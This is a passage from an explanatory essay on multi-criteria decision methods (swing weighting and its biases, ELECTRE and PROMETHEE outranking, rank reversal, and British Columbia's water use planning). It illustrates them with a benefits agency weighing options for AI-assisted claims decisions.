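| Ratio | How many times as important is cost as the gap between groups? | Ten times |
| Swing | If cutting cost from $34 million to $14 million is worth 100 points, how many is cutting denials from 200 to 80 worth? | 40 points |
| Tradeoff | One process has 80 wrongful denials and a 60-day wait. Another has 200 wrongful denials. How long a wait would make the two equally good? | 20 days |
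| Pricing out | How much would you pay each year to cut denials from 200 to 80? | $8 million |

A person with perfectly stable values who kept the ranges in mind would get the same weights from all four methods. Borcherding and colleagues used three tests to see how far real people fell short of this. Internal consistency measured how well someone's ranking of the criteria agreed with their numbers under the same method. For example, a person who ranks waiting above denials but gives denials more points is inconsistent. Convergent validity measured how similar the weights from different methods were. External validity measured how closely participants' weights matched those of managers at the Department of Energy.

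No method did well on every measure. The ratio and swing methods were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with other methods, but their weights matched the managers' poorly. The tradeoff method was the least consistent. Pricing out disagreed most with the other methods but came closest to the managers' weights. Borcherding and colleagues concluded that the mismatch with the managers' weights casts doubt on the usefulness of the ratio and swing methods. They recommended pricing out and the tradeoff method, with careful interactive questioning to make the tradeoff method more consistent.

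This verdict on swing weighting is rather harsh because it uses the managers' weights as the right answer. In the 1986 analysis, the managers stated their values in dollars, as people also do in pricing out, so the close match may partly reflect a shared method. The managers also worked for the office that had to build the repository. A participant who cared less about cost than they did could have used swing weighting correctly and still failed this test.

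The consistency results are easier to trust because they compare each person's answers only with that person's other answers. They count against the tradeoff method, which has the strongest theoretical basis of the four. Its inconsistencies have prompted attempts to improve it, including the flexible, interactive version proposed in *A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models*. Consistency isn't sufficient, though, since someone can consistently ignore the ranges.

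### Weights that barely respond to range

Suppose the agency adds a fifth option, E, which uses no AI and hires many more caseworkers. It would produce 90 wrongful denials, a 15-day wait and a 2-point gap, and it would cost $74 million a year. This triples the range of costs, from $20 million to $60 million, and leaves the other ranges unchanged. The managers should therefore triple their points for cost, from 100 to 300. If they do, D still scores higher than C, 87.5 to 81.25.

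But some managers might leave cost at 100 points because it matters no more to them than before. C would then score 79.2 and D 75. This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of two options after someone adds, removes or replaces a third. E has changed the managers' first choice even though it scores only 45.8 with these weights.

Experiments suggest that this is a common mistake. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results on an index that equals 0 if people leave their weights alone when the range changes and 1 if they adjust them as much as the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber, who devised the index in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found values between 0.17 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Beattie and Baron found no response to the range in five of six experiments. People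 did respond in the sixth, where they judged artificial scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that they could not relate to anything they knew. People may usually rely on their own idea of a normal range and ignore the one they are given.

The choice of weighting method makes a large difference. Fischer (1995) compared three methods in two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. According to Monat's summary, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 with tradeoffs. This is the best evidence for using swing weighting instead of plain importance ratings, though it also shows that swing weighting solves only part of the problem.

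Monat gives an example in which a partial correction would not be enough. A buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive, an Accord, has the best fuel economy, performance and style. If the buyer doesn't adjust this weight for the small range in prices, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, beats the Accord by 7.0 to 3.0. A full correction cuts the weight of price to 0.18, and the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With an index of 0.62, as in Fischer's swing weighting, the weight falls only to 0.51, and the Cavalier still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

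Monat designed this example to expose the problem, giving heavy weight to a criterion on which the options hardly differ, and accepts that adjusting weights too little often leaves the choice unchanged. The benefits agency is less vulnerable to this error. After option E is added, the agency's managers need only raise the weight on cost from 100 points to just over 150 to keep D ahead, although the correct weight is 300.

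Monat proposes using fixed scales. The decision-maker sets the ends of each scale from experience, for example $0 and $100 million for the agency's yearly cost, and then rates importance. Adding option E would not change the other options' scores, so nobody would need to adjust their weights. Monat also reports experimental support for the method. But the weight for cost would still refer to a range, now $100 million wide, and the method works only if people have that range in mind when they say how important cost is. The method is also harder to apply when stakeholders disagree, because each group may have its own idea of the best and worst imaginable cost, and their weights would then not be comparable.

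A simpler remedy is to show people the ranges while they assign points. Marttunen and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced the bias, and others in which training participants helped.

### Weights that depend on the tree

Suppose the agency divides cost into three criteria: staff, software and appeals. The total at stake is still $20 million, so the three parts together should get the same weight as cost did before. But people tend to give the parts more combined weight than they gave the whole. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied this splitting bias in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* by asking people to weight objectives at different levels of detail. Marttunen and colleagues found five experiments on the bias, and all five reported different weights for split and unsplit objectives. The bias can persist even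 when researchers tell people to avoid it.

Several experiments also found that the average weight of an objective, across a large group of people, is close to 1/n, where n is the number of objectives. If the agency's participants followed this pattern exactly, cost would get a quarter of the weight as one of four criteria, and half if it were split into three of six criteria. C would win the first case by 63.75 to D's 50, and D would win the second by 66.7 to 59.2, assuming each part of the cost gives the options the same scores as the total.

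Splitting has this effect mainly when people weight all the detailed objectives at once. Many analysts instead ask people to divide the weight between the main branches of the tree first, and then divide each branch's share among its objectives. This can produce the opposite problem. Suppose the agency's tree has one branch for the treatment of claimants, containing denials, waiting and the gap, and another for cost. Someone who gives each branch half the weight and then divides the first branch evenly gives denials a sixth of the total and cost a half. D wins again, by the same 66.7 to 59.2.

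Marttunen, Belton and Lienert call this the asymmetry bias. They looked for it in 61 real environmental and energy cases from 25 countries, which contained 230 sets of weights from individuals or groups. Twenty-three of the cases had lopsided trees and reported several sets of weights. In 71 per cent of the 103 sets from these cases, objectives in the smallest branch got more weight on average than those in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two branches got roughly equal total weight, regardless of how many objectives each contained.

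They also examined 20 sets of weights in which the most heavily weighted objective was not in the most heavily weighted branch. In 17 of these, it was in the branch with the fewest objectives. This is partly arithmetic, because a smaller branch divides its weight among fewer objectives.

This doesn't prove that the weights were wrong, since nobody can observe people's true preferences directly. Some participants may really have cared most about the objectives in small branches, but it seems unlikely that so many people's values would happen to follow the shape of the tree.

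In the same cases, when a tree had more than 20 detailed objectives, over two-thirds of them had a weight of 0.05 or less. In three cases with between 17 and 27 objectives, the five to eight least important ones together counted as much as the most important one. Many minor objectives could therefore together outweigh the main one, even if no participant intended this.

Environmental objectives got an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22. Marttunen and colleagues suggest that this is because few of the participants would have had to pay for the projects, some people refuse on principle to trade nature for money, and some questions may have left out the ranges. The benefits agency should likewise expect economic objectives to get less weight if it asks only people who never deal with its budget, and more if it asks only its budget officers.

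They recommend simplifying any tree with more than about 15 objectives, avoiding very lopsided or deep trees, and asking questions that compare objectives in different branches. In the two-branch example, the agency could ask whether saving $20 million a year matters three times as much as preventing 1,200 wrongful denials. If someone says no, the weights contain an error that was hard to see in the tree.

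Analysts can also try to correct the weights afterwards. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a model that estimates how far the tree has distorted people's weights and removes the distortion. The model assumes that people start from equal weights and don't move far enough away from them, which Jacobi and Hobbs's own results supported. In real cases, Marttunen and colleagues found that the lowest weight among the main objectives averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and that only 5 per cent of the sets of weights were close to equal. People do move away from equal weights, then, but we can't tell from these figures whether they move far enough. Because a corrected weight is not one the person gave, the agency should show it to them before using it.

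### Starting points and rankings

The starting number can also affect people's answers. In swing weighting, everyone begins by giving the top criterion 100 points, and people who adjust too little from that number will give the lesser criteria too many points. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) cites earlier experiments that found this pattern in a task with known correct weights. The error makes the weights more equal, which in the agency's case favours C. But either group's weights would have to move about halfway to equal before C overtook that group's favourite.

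The tradeoff method instead starts with the analyst choosing one criterion to compare with all the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with 336 people who weighted three features of an apartment. The choice of reference criterion significantly affected the weights. Using both the most and the least important criteria as references reduced the bias. An agency that prefers tradeoff questions could therefore ask two sets, one for each reference, though the interview would take longer.

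It is also possible to ask for less. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, reviews methods that need only a ranking of the criteria. A well-known one, the rank-order centroid, takes the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. For N criteria, the one ranked in position i gets

wᵢ = (1/N) (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N)

With four criteria, the formula gives weights of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, close to the advocates' own weights (0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05). B still wins for the advocates and D for the managers. Danielson reports that in simulations on random problems this formula picked the best option more often than equal weights did, although newer formulas do better. It suits people with one dominant concern, but it would give too much weight to the top criterion for someone who sees all four as nearly equal. People must also rank the swings,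 or the problem with "importance" returns.

Parnell and Trainor use rankings to bring a group to agreement. Each member spreads 100 points over the criteria, those with unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again until it agrees on a ranking. Members then choose weights that fit the ranking, and the analyst averages the weights. This may work for engineers designing a system together, but the agency's two groups would probably fail to agree on a ranking, because the managers put cost first and the advocates put it last. Parnell and Trainor also advise recording any remaining disagreement and testing whether it changes the preferred option, which it does for the agency.

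### Eleven stakeholders on a German campus

Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, applied swing weighting to a real planning problem: how to supply Ruhr University Bochum with carbon-free energy by 2045. They interviewed 16 people about their objectives and built a tree with five branches and 11 measures. A computer model then generated 691 possible energy systems, each costing at most 30 per cent more than the cheapest. Twelve of the 16 people gave swing weights in a second interview, two of them jointly, which made 11 stakeholders. They included managers, students, staff, energy experts, the state agency that owns the buildings and a climate group.

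Some participants did not give the answers the method needs. One declined to weight the environmental objectives, explaining that long professional experience in the field made it hard to state general preferences using the chosen measures. Another gave a diverse energy supply a weight of zero because more kinds of equipment would require more staff. A low weight can therefore mean that someone objects to the measure, and an analyst who collects only the numbers would miss this.

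No energy system was in every stakeholder's top 10 per cent. People with similar rankings came from different kinds of organisation, so treating "the managers" or "the advocates" as a single voice, as the benefits example does, may hide disagreements within each group. But every system in every stakeholder's top 10 per cent used a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre at full capacity. A group that cannot agree on a whole option may still agree on some of its components.

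The most serious difficulty was with the additive model itself. When Bergup and colleagues described hypothetical options to test whether good results on one objective could make up for bad results on another, most stakeholders rejected what the model implied. The researchers therefore used a more general formula:

V(a) = (Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here vᵢ(a) runs from 0 to 1. When γ is 1, this is the ordinary additive model. As γ falls towards 0, a very low score on one criterion lowers the total more, and good scores on other criteria compensate for it less. Bergup and colleagues set γ to 0.2.

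This choice can matter more than the weights. If the benefits agency uses the same formula with γ at 0.2 and converts the results to a 100-point scale, C scores 66 and B scores 62 under the advocates' weights. Under the managers' weights, C scores 61 and D scores 24. C is now the first choice of both groups, although neither has changed its weights.

The agency should be cautious about this apparent consensus. An option scores zero on a criterion when it is the worst of the four, and C wins largely because it is the only option with no zeros. B scores zero on cost although it costs only $4 million more than the present process, and adding a more expensive option would raise that score without changing what B costs. Before using a formula that gives low scores so much influence, the agency would need to ask its stakeholders which results they consider unacceptable and set the bottom of each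 scale there.

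## Outranking in a Finnish waste plan, and tests of its rankings

Most of the stakeholders in Bochum did not accept that good results on some objectives could make up for bad results on others. Outranking methods start from the same objection. They compare options in pairs by something like a vote among the criteria, in which some count more than others.

Bernard Roy and his colleagues developed these methods in France in the late 1960s, after difficulties with using value functions in practice, according to Bouyssou in *Outranking Methods*. An additive model needs somebody to say how much of one criterion they would give up for another. In public decisions, the decision-maker is often an abstraction, such as the state or the region, whose preferences are only partly formed. Roy's school therefore doubts that true weights exist for an analyst to discover. The experiments on swing weighting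 give this view some support, since people's weights changed with the shape of the tree and the way researchers asked for them.

Roy's school also objects to compensation. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *ELECTRE Methods*, a group that includes Roy, give the example of two options scored out of ten on four equally weighted criteria. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher average, 8.125 to 8.1, although it is far behind on the last criterion. If the second option's third score rises from 7.3 to 7.5, the second wins by 8.15 to 8.125. Figueira and colleagues think this change is too small to reverse a preference. (A supporter of the additive model could reply that the averages correctly show a near tie.)

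### Concordance and the kernel

Roy's first outranking method, ELECTRE I, dates from 1968. It uses a concordance index, c(x, y), which is the total weight of the criteria on which option x is at least as good as option y. The weights add up to 1. Option x outranks option y if

c(x, y) ≥ s, and gⱼ(y) − gⱼ(x) ≤ vⱼ on every criterion j

Here gⱼ(x) is the performance of x on criterion j, measured so that higher is better. The concordance threshold, s, sets how large a majority x needs to outrank y. The veto threshold, vⱼ, is the largest shortfall on criterion j that x can have and still outrank y.

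The table gives the concordance indices for the benefits agency, using the average of the advocates' and managers' weights (0.35 for denials, 0.175 for the gap, 0.20 for waiting and 0.275 for cost). Each figure is the weight in favour of the row option over the column option.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: present process | – | 0.45 | 0.175 | 0.525 |
| B: AI advises, caseworkers decide | 0.55 | – | 0.525 | 0.525 |
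| C: AI decides clear cases | 0.825 | 0.475 | – | 0.525 |
| D: AI decides all, human appeal | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 | – |

If a bare majority of the weight is enough, B outranks all the others. With the same weights, C scored highest in the additive model. C is 20 days faster than B and $10 million a year cheaper, and these large advantages raise its additive score. The concordance index counts only the fact that C is ahead on those two criteria, which together have slightly less than half the weight.

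A decision that rests on a bare majority of the weight is fragile because a small change in the weights can reverse it. Moving 0.03 of the weight from denials to cost would give waiting and cost a combined weight of 0.505. D, which currently outranks no other option, would then outrank all three. The same shift in the additive model leaves C well ahead.

Analysts therefore usually set a higher threshold. At 0.6, the only outranking relation is C over A. B, C and D become incomparable, meaning that none of them outranks another. This indicates that the criteria conflict too much to support a ranking. Two options are indifferent, by contrast, when each outranks the other because each is at least as good on enough criteria.

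ELECTRE I uses these pairwise results to find the kernel, the set of options left for the agency's final decision. No option in the kernel outranks another option in it, and every option outside is outranked by at least one inside. At a threshold of 0.6, the kernel contains B, C and D, so the method removes only the present process. A dominance test would not remove it, because dominance requires an option to be at least as good on every criterion, which amounts to a threshold of 1. A lower threshold removes more options, but with less support from the criteria.

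The kernel can also give odd results. With the advocates' own weights and a threshold of 0.7, B outranks C and C outranks A, but B does not outrank A, because only 0.65 of the weight supports it. The kernel is then A and B, and it includes A because the only option that outranks A is C, which is outside the kernel. An agency that applied the rule mechanically would keep A, the present process, on its shortlist and discard C, which is better than A on three of the four criteria.

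Dias and Rocha, in *A stochastic method for exploiting outranking relations in multicriteria choice problems*, propose a different rule. They imagine a person who holds one option, comes across the others at random and swaps whenever the new one is preferable. Someone who started with A would eventually swap it for C, then swap C for B, and keep B.

Dias and Rocha also revisit the French postal service's comparison of nine parcel-sorting machines. At a threshold of 0.7, the kernel contained three machines. One had an index of 0.692 against another, so it would have outranked that machine at a threshold of 0.69.

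### Vetoes and votes

The managers' weights for waiting and cost sum to 0.75. D is the best option on both, so at a threshold of 0.7 it outranks every other option and is the only one in the kernel. D is also the managers' choice under the additive model.

Suppose the agency adds a veto threshold of 80 extra wrongful denials per 10,000 claims. D has 120 more than B and 90 more than C, so it can no longer outrank either of them, however much time and money it saves. C still outranks A and B, and the kernel becomes C and D. D therefore no longer wins outright, but the veto does not reject it.

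D also still outranks A, because it has only 60 more wrongful denials than the present process. A veto depends on which options the agency is comparing. If the agency thinks 200 wrongful denials per 10,000 claims is unacceptable whatever the alternatives, it needs a minimum standard, like the release rules that let a single failed test block an AI system.

Bouyssou explains how an analyst can find a veto threshold by asking about imaginary options. The analyst might ask the managers about a process that is cheaper, faster and more even between groups than a rival, but has 120 more wrongful denials. If they judge it at least as good as the rival, the denials criterion needs no veto. If they don't, the analyst lowers the 120 until they do, and sets the threshold slightly above that number.

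Using swing weights in these calculations is a simplification. Swing weights are exchange rates between criteria, and they depend on how far apart the best and worst options are. In ELECTRE, a criterion's weight is the number of votes it has, and Figueira and colleagues stress that this number does not depend on the range of the scale. A is only $4 million cheaper than B, but it gets all of cost's votes against B, just as D does for being $20 million cheaper. The agency should therefore ask new questions before using an outranking method, such as which groups of criteria should be enough to settle a decision by themselves.

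Figueira and colleagues also say the ELECTRE methods suit problems with more than five criteria, up to about a dozen. With only four criteria, a single one can easily decide whether a majority exists.

### Thresholds for small differences

ELECTRE I gives a criterion's full weight to an option that is ahead by a trivial amount. ELECTRE III, which Roy published in 1978, softens this with two more thresholds for each criterion. Differences up to the indifference threshold, q, do not count. Differences of at least the preference threshold, p, count in full. If x is worse than y by an amount d, the criterion's support for the claim that x is at least as good as y is

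1 if d ≤ q; (p − d)/(p − q) if q < d < p; 0 if d ≥ p

The concordance index adds up this support, multiplied by the weights. Suppose the agency chooses these thresholds:

| Criterion | Indifference threshold (q) | Preference threshold (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Denials per 10,000 claims | 10 | 50 |
| Waiting (days) | 5 | 15 |
| Gap (percentage points) | 1 | 2 |
| Cost (million dollars) | 2 | 6 |

With the averaged weights, B's case against C stays at 0.525, because B is clearly worse on waiting and cost. C's case against B rises from 0.475 to 0.825. C's gap is only one point larger than B's, so it no longer counts against C. C's 30 extra wrongful denials fall halfway between the two thresholds, so C gets half of that criterion's weight. The thresholds reverse the majority that favoured B, so choosing them is a value judgment as well as a judgment about measurement error, and advocates could reasonably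 object to ignoring a one-point gap.

Vetoes also become gradual. Discordance, Dⱼ, is 0 up to the preference threshold and rises in a straight line to 1 at the veto threshold. The analyst then calculates the credibility of the claim that x outranks y:

S(x, y) = c(x, y) × Π (1 − Dⱼ)/(1 − c(x, y))

The product covers only the criteria on which discordance is greater than concordance. For example, if A had 125 wrongful denials instead of 140, D would have 75 more than A. With a preference threshold of 50 and a veto threshold of 80, the discordance would be 0.83. D's concordance against A, using the managers' weights, is 0.75, so the credibility would be 0.75 × 0.167/0.25, or 0.5. If D had 80 more denials than A, the credibility would be zero.

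ELECTRE III ranks options through a procedure called distillation, which builds one order from the top down and another from the bottom up. It then combines the two orders into a final ranking, which leaves a pair of options incomparable if the two orders rank them in opposite ways.

PROMETHEE II, from a family of methods that J.P. Brans introduced in 1982, always gives a complete ranking. De Smet, in *PROMETHEE methods*, describes the steps. The analyst finds the difference between two options on each criterion, converts it to a degree of preference, and adds these up using the weights. In a common version, which Flachs and De Smet (2026) use in *Recent developments in sensitivity analysis for PROMETHEE methods*, an advantage of d gives a preference of

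P(d) = 0 if d ≤ 0; d/p if 0 < d ≤ p; 1 if d > p

The weighted total, π(x, y), measures how strongly the criteria prefer x to y. An option's net flow is its average preference over the others minus their average preference over it:

φ(x) = [1/(n − 1)] Σ [π(x, y) − π(y, x)]

where n is the number of options and the sum runs over all the others.

If the agency counts every advantage in full (p = 0) and uses the averaged weights, the net flows are 0.217 for C, 0.067 for B, −0.050 for D and −0.233 for A. C comes first, even though B beats it in a direct comparison, because C beats A by a large margin.

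At the other extreme, if the preference threshold p on each criterion equals the full range between the best and worst options, the net flows give the same ranking as an additive model with straight-line scores. Raising p therefore moves the method from counting votes towards adding up values. The effects of changing p are hard to predict because, as Flachs and De Smet point out, the ranking does not respond to it linearly.

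### Waste management in Oulu and Uusimaa

In 1993 planners in the Oulu region of Finland used ELECTRE III to help choose a system for managing municipal waste. Hokkanen and Salminen (1997), in *Choosing a solid waste management system using multicriteria decision analysis*, report that the method proved useful, especially because there were many decision-makers and the outcomes were uncertain. ELECTRE III's thresholds suited the rough data because they let planners ignore small differences between forecasts.

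The same two analysts and a colleague later described the conditions for this work in Finnish municipalities (Lahdelma, Salminen and Hokkanen, *Using Multicriteria Methods in Environmental Planning and Management*). A municipal board has between 5 and 20 members, and a council may have about 100. Most members have other full-time jobs, and analysts can often ask for their preferences only once. Some refuse to give weights because they do not want to commit early or reveal their position publicly.

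Even when everyone answers, combining the answers is difficult. Lahdelma and colleagues warn that averaging conflicting weights can produce a solution nobody wants, and recommend using ranges or distributions of weights instead. The benefits agency was lucky that both groups liked C fairly well. ELECTRE does not remove this problem, because somebody still has to decide how much weight each criterion gets.

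*Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods* (Wang and Triantaphyllou, 2008) describes the Oulu problem as having 22 options and eight criteria, and gives a ranking with five options tied for first place. That is a useful shortlist, but decision-makers would need some other reason to choose among the five. Wang and Triantaphyllou also ranked the options with a method that multiplies weighted ratios of performance, which put the same five at the top in a definite order. *ELECTRE III and IV Decision Aids in an Environmental Problem*, by Hokkanen and Salminen, likewise found that the two ELECTRE methods gave results close to those of value functions in two Finnish waste cases and in random problems. The choice of method may therefore matter less for finding a group of good options than for choosing the best one.

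Hokkanen, Rossi and colleagues describe an earlier decision in the Uusimaa region, which surrounds Helsinki, in *The choice of a solid waste management system*. A supervision group chose the criteria, and each municipality's managers of environmental and technical affairs set the weights. The analysts used ELECTRE II, an older version without indifference or preference thresholds. The method ranked an incineration option first, but the municipalities chose the option in second place.

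This was not necessarily a failure. Lahdelma and colleagues say decision-makers often ask for a full ranking so that they can choose the second or third option if they have a reason to. But officials had supplied the weights, and the municipalities may have had different priorities. A ranking based on officials' values does little to help elected members explain why they chose another option.

The Finnish analysts later changed their approach. Of the ten applications from the 1990s that Lahdelma and colleagues list, the first four used ELECTRE or PROMETHEE, and the other six used a family of methods called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. These methods calculate which weights would make each option the best and what share of all possible weights they make up, so the analyst does not need agreed weights.

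### When a losing option gets worse

Wang and Triantaphyllou tested whether ELECTRE II and III rank options consistently. The first test checked whether the best option stayed the same, as it should, when they replaced a losing option with a worse one and left everything else unchanged. In the second, they compared the options two at a time and checked the results for contradictions, such as x beating y, y beating z, and z beating x. The third test checked whether a ranking built from these pairs matched the original ranking of all the options together.

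One example came from a choice among five sites for a wastewater plant in Galway, Ireland. ELECTRE II ranked site 2 first and site 5 second. Wang and Triantaphyllou then lowered the scores of site 3, which had come third, by one point on each of the seven criteria. Site 5 moved up to tie with site 2 for first place, although neither site's scores had changed.

They trace such changes mainly to the step that turns pairwise results into a ranking. Suppose x and y are indifferent, and x outranks z strongly but y outranks it only weakly. ELECTRE II places x above y. If z gets worse, both may outrank it strongly, and then x no longer ranks above y. A second cause is that some values used in the calculations, such as the largest difference between any two options, depend on the whole set of options.

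To see how often this happens, they generated 10,000 random problems for each of many combinations of numbers of options and criteria. In the first test, the best option changed in less than 20 per cent of problems for ELECTRE II and less than 25 per cent for ELECTRE III. The rate generally rose with the number of options, but as criteria were added it rose at first and then fell. Contradictions between pairs were much more common, and occurred in almost every problem with about seven or nine options and certain numbers of criteria.

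Wang and Triantaphyllou also examined ten published cases. Six, including Oulu, failed the first test, and nine failed the second. The one case that passed the second test failed the third. All four cases with more than ten options failed the first test, but only two of the six smaller cases did, so a deployer with a short list has less to worry about.

In these rates, Wang and Triantaphyllou count it as a failure when an option joins or leaves a tie for first place, which is less serious than a new outright winner. They tested each random problem with only one randomly chosen replacement, so a problem that passed might have failed with another. They seem to have tried several replacements in the published cases, which would make failures easier to find. Random problems may also contain more or fewer close contests than real ones.

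The benefits agency can have the same problem with PROMETHEE II. The middle column of this table shows the net flows if the agency discovers that the present process costs $35 million a year instead of $30 million. The last column shows the net flows if the agency drops the present process from the comparison.

| Option | Original figures | A costs $35 million | A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.233 | −0.417 | – |
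| B | 0.067 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.000 |
| D | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |

In both cases the agency's recommendation changes from C to B, although it has learned nothing new about either. At $30 million, A was cheaper than B, which gave A some votes in that comparison. At $35 million, A is more expensive than B, so B wins by more. C was already cheaper than A, so it gains nothing from the change.

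Later work on PROMETHEE has studied when rank reversal can happen. Verly and De Smet (2013), in *Some results about rank reversal instances in the PROMETHEE methods*, measured its frequency in artificial data and gave conditions that rule it out. Dejaegere and De Smet (2022), in *A new threshold for the detection of possible rank reversal occurrences*, noted that only options with similar net flows can change places, and offered a stricter test of which pairs might do so.

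"Similar" can be a loose standard when there are few options. Removing one option changes the difference between two others' total flows, before averaging, by at most 2. Two options are therefore certain to keep their order only if their net flows differ by more than 2/(n − 1), where n is the number of options. This threshold is 0.1 with 21 options but 0.67 with four, and no pair in the agency's original ranking is that far apart.

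Researchers still disagree about how to measure the frequency of reversals across methods. Jiang, Liao and De Baets (2024) identify several weaknesses in earlier simulations. But an analyst can test a particular decision directly. In *Algorithmic Detection of Rank Reversals, Transitivity Violations, and Decomposition Inconsistencies*, Borda, Cabral and colleagues (2025) add Wang and Triantaphyllou's three tests to Scikit-Criteria, a free software library. The library's version of the first test repeatedly makes each losing option worse in turn and records whether the winner changes.

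### Are reversals reasonable?

Figueira and Roy (2009) soon replied for Roy's school in *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives"*. They accepted that Wang and Triantaphyllou had found real limitations but interpreted them differently. In a longer account, Figueira and colleagues argue that a reversal shows the comparison between two options was weak to begin with, and that it is not an error because there is no true ranking to find. They add that a stable answer can still be meaningless, for example when an analyst treats rough scores as precise quantities.

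The reply is convincing about contradictions between pairs. Majority voting can produce cycles even when every voter is consistent, and Figueira and colleagues cite a calculation that this happens half the time with 25 voters and 11 candidates. A method that treats criteria as voters can produce cycles too. An objection to these cycles is an objection to voting among criteria, and the second test adds little to it.

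The argument about weak comparisons is also partly right. Wang and Triantaphyllou themselves say that reversals tend to occur when options are close. But a ranking doesn't show how close the options are, so a council given a list with site 2 at the top would need an analyst to run further tests to learn how little separates it from site 5.

Figueira and colleagues also say that reversals require a changing set of options, whereas many real decisions have a small, fixed set. This is less persuasive. The agency had the same four options throughout, and a corrected cost estimate for the least attractive one was enough to change the winner. Such corrections are routine. (People can also add an option on purpose to cause a reversal, and Coquelet, Dejaegere and De Smet (2023) show how to identify ones that would work.)

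In a doctoral thesis, Dejaegere (2022) offers a stronger defence and argues that PROMETHEE II uses third options by design, so reversals are inherent in it. This explains the reversals but doesn't justify them to the people affected. A claimants' group could fairly ask why the cost of a process nobody plans to keep should determine whether caseworkers or an AI system decide clear cases.

Adding option E could also reverse the additive ranking, but only if the managers failed to adjust their weights. The PROMETHEE II ranking reverses even if everyone applies the method correctly.

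The problem lies in the rankings, and an agency can use outranking without them. In ELECTRE I, whether B outranks C depends only on B, C, the weights and the thresholds, so new information about A cannot affect it. The agency could also use ELECTRE Tri, which compares each option with fixed limits and sorts it into a category, such as "advised only after significant changes". Figueira and colleagues confirm that the other options do not affect an option's category. If several options reach the best category, the agency would have to choose among them in some other way.

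## Negotiating over a shared table of consequences: British Columbia's dams

Swing weighting and outranking start from a fixed set of options and turn people's values into scores or rankings. In the late 1990s, the Canadian province of British Columbia instead brought people who disagreed about its hydroelectric dams together in committees. Each committee worked from a single consequence table, invented new options as it went, and tried to agree on one.

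### A utility in trouble over fish

BC Hydro, the province's power company, completed most of its facilities in the 1960s, under water licences with few if any environmental conditions. *Water for Power, Water for Nature* (Mattison, Nowlan and colleagues, 2014) describes the legal conflict that followed. From 1977, Canadian law prohibited harm to fish habitat without a minister's permission, which BC Hydro's dams did not have. The company could hardly run them without breaking the law, and fisheries officials could act only after the damage was done. In 1991, officials charged BC Hydro over spills from Terzaghi Dam on the Bridge River.

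The parties also disagreed about the facts. When BC Hydro drained much of a reservoir in 1996, a special auditor concluded that this had killed a substantial number of fish, but a later review involving the company concluded that it had not. In the same year, a consultant reported that six of ten facilities were operating in breach of their licences, but the province and BC Hydro checked and found that one was.

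Meanwhile, a committee of residents, interest groups, officials, BC Hydro and the Katzie First Nation had agreed on a new way to run the dam on the Alouette River. In November 1996 the province announced a programme called water use planning to do the same elsewhere. The first round of plans took 14 years.

Mattison was comptroller of water rights, the office that approved the plans, and a co-author sat on one of the committees. They know the programme well, but their favourable account is not independent.

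### The committees and their steps

Each river system had its own committee, with 13 members at Bridge River and 40 at Coquitlam. Members came from local communities, environmental groups, government agencies, First Nations and BC Hydro. BC Hydro had the same standing as the other members, although it also ran the consultation and wrote the draft plan. Each committee could only recommend a plan, and the comptroller made the decision.

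The committees used structured decision making, which divides a decision into steps. Members first agree on objectives and a performance measure for each. They then develop options, and specialists estimate the consequences. Members discuss tradeoffs only after that, and they can return to an earlier step whenever the table of consequences helps them think of a better idea. On the Cheakamus River, for example, the committee set objectives for power, First Nations, recreation, flooding, fish and aquatic ecosystems. It then reviewed 25 options, which BC Hydro ran through a computer model of its operations.

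The province let First Nations use the committees to discuss how BC Hydro would run the dams in future, but set up separate negotiations for the flooding and lost fisheries that the dams had already caused. At Bridge River, the St'át'imc Nation attended parts of the committee's work as observers while it negotiated with BC Hydro over past damage. The committee finished in 2001, but the plan had to wait until 2011 for a settlement with the St'át'imc over the damage excluded from the consequence table.

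### Inventing better options

At first the committees mostly compared different ways of releasing water. Water released for fish often bypasses a dam's turbines, so each improvement for the river meant less electricity every year. Members later asked for physical changes, such as a new outlet low in the dam or a better stream channel below it. Many of these helped fish for a one-off cost much lower than the value of the lost power.

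The Coquitlam committee had a harder problem because its reservoir also supplies drinking water to the Vancouver area. In summer there was not enough water for fish, households and cheap power. In October 2001, after two years of work, a 12-hour meeting ended with more than one member blocking every option. The committee then agreed to study the river's needs for two more years. In 2003 it unanimously accepted a new option, nicknamed "Share the Pain", though some members had reservations. The committee had improved this option by giving fish priority for water all year instead of only from October to June. The regional water authority could accept this partly because it was upgrading its other supplies.

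The benefits agency can also look for a new option. The claimants' advocates dislike option C because of its wrongful denials and gap in error rates, so someone might suggest having a team of caseworkers review the AI system's denials before they take effect.

| Option | Denials per 10,000 | Waiting (days) | Gap (points) | Cost (million dollars) | Advocates' score | Managers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
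| A: present process | 140 | 60 | 2 | 30 | 56 | 25 |
| B: AI advises, caseworkers decide | 80 | 40 | 3 | 34 | 78.5 | 33.75 |
| C: AI decides clear cases | 110 | 20 | 4 | 24 | 67 | 62.5 |
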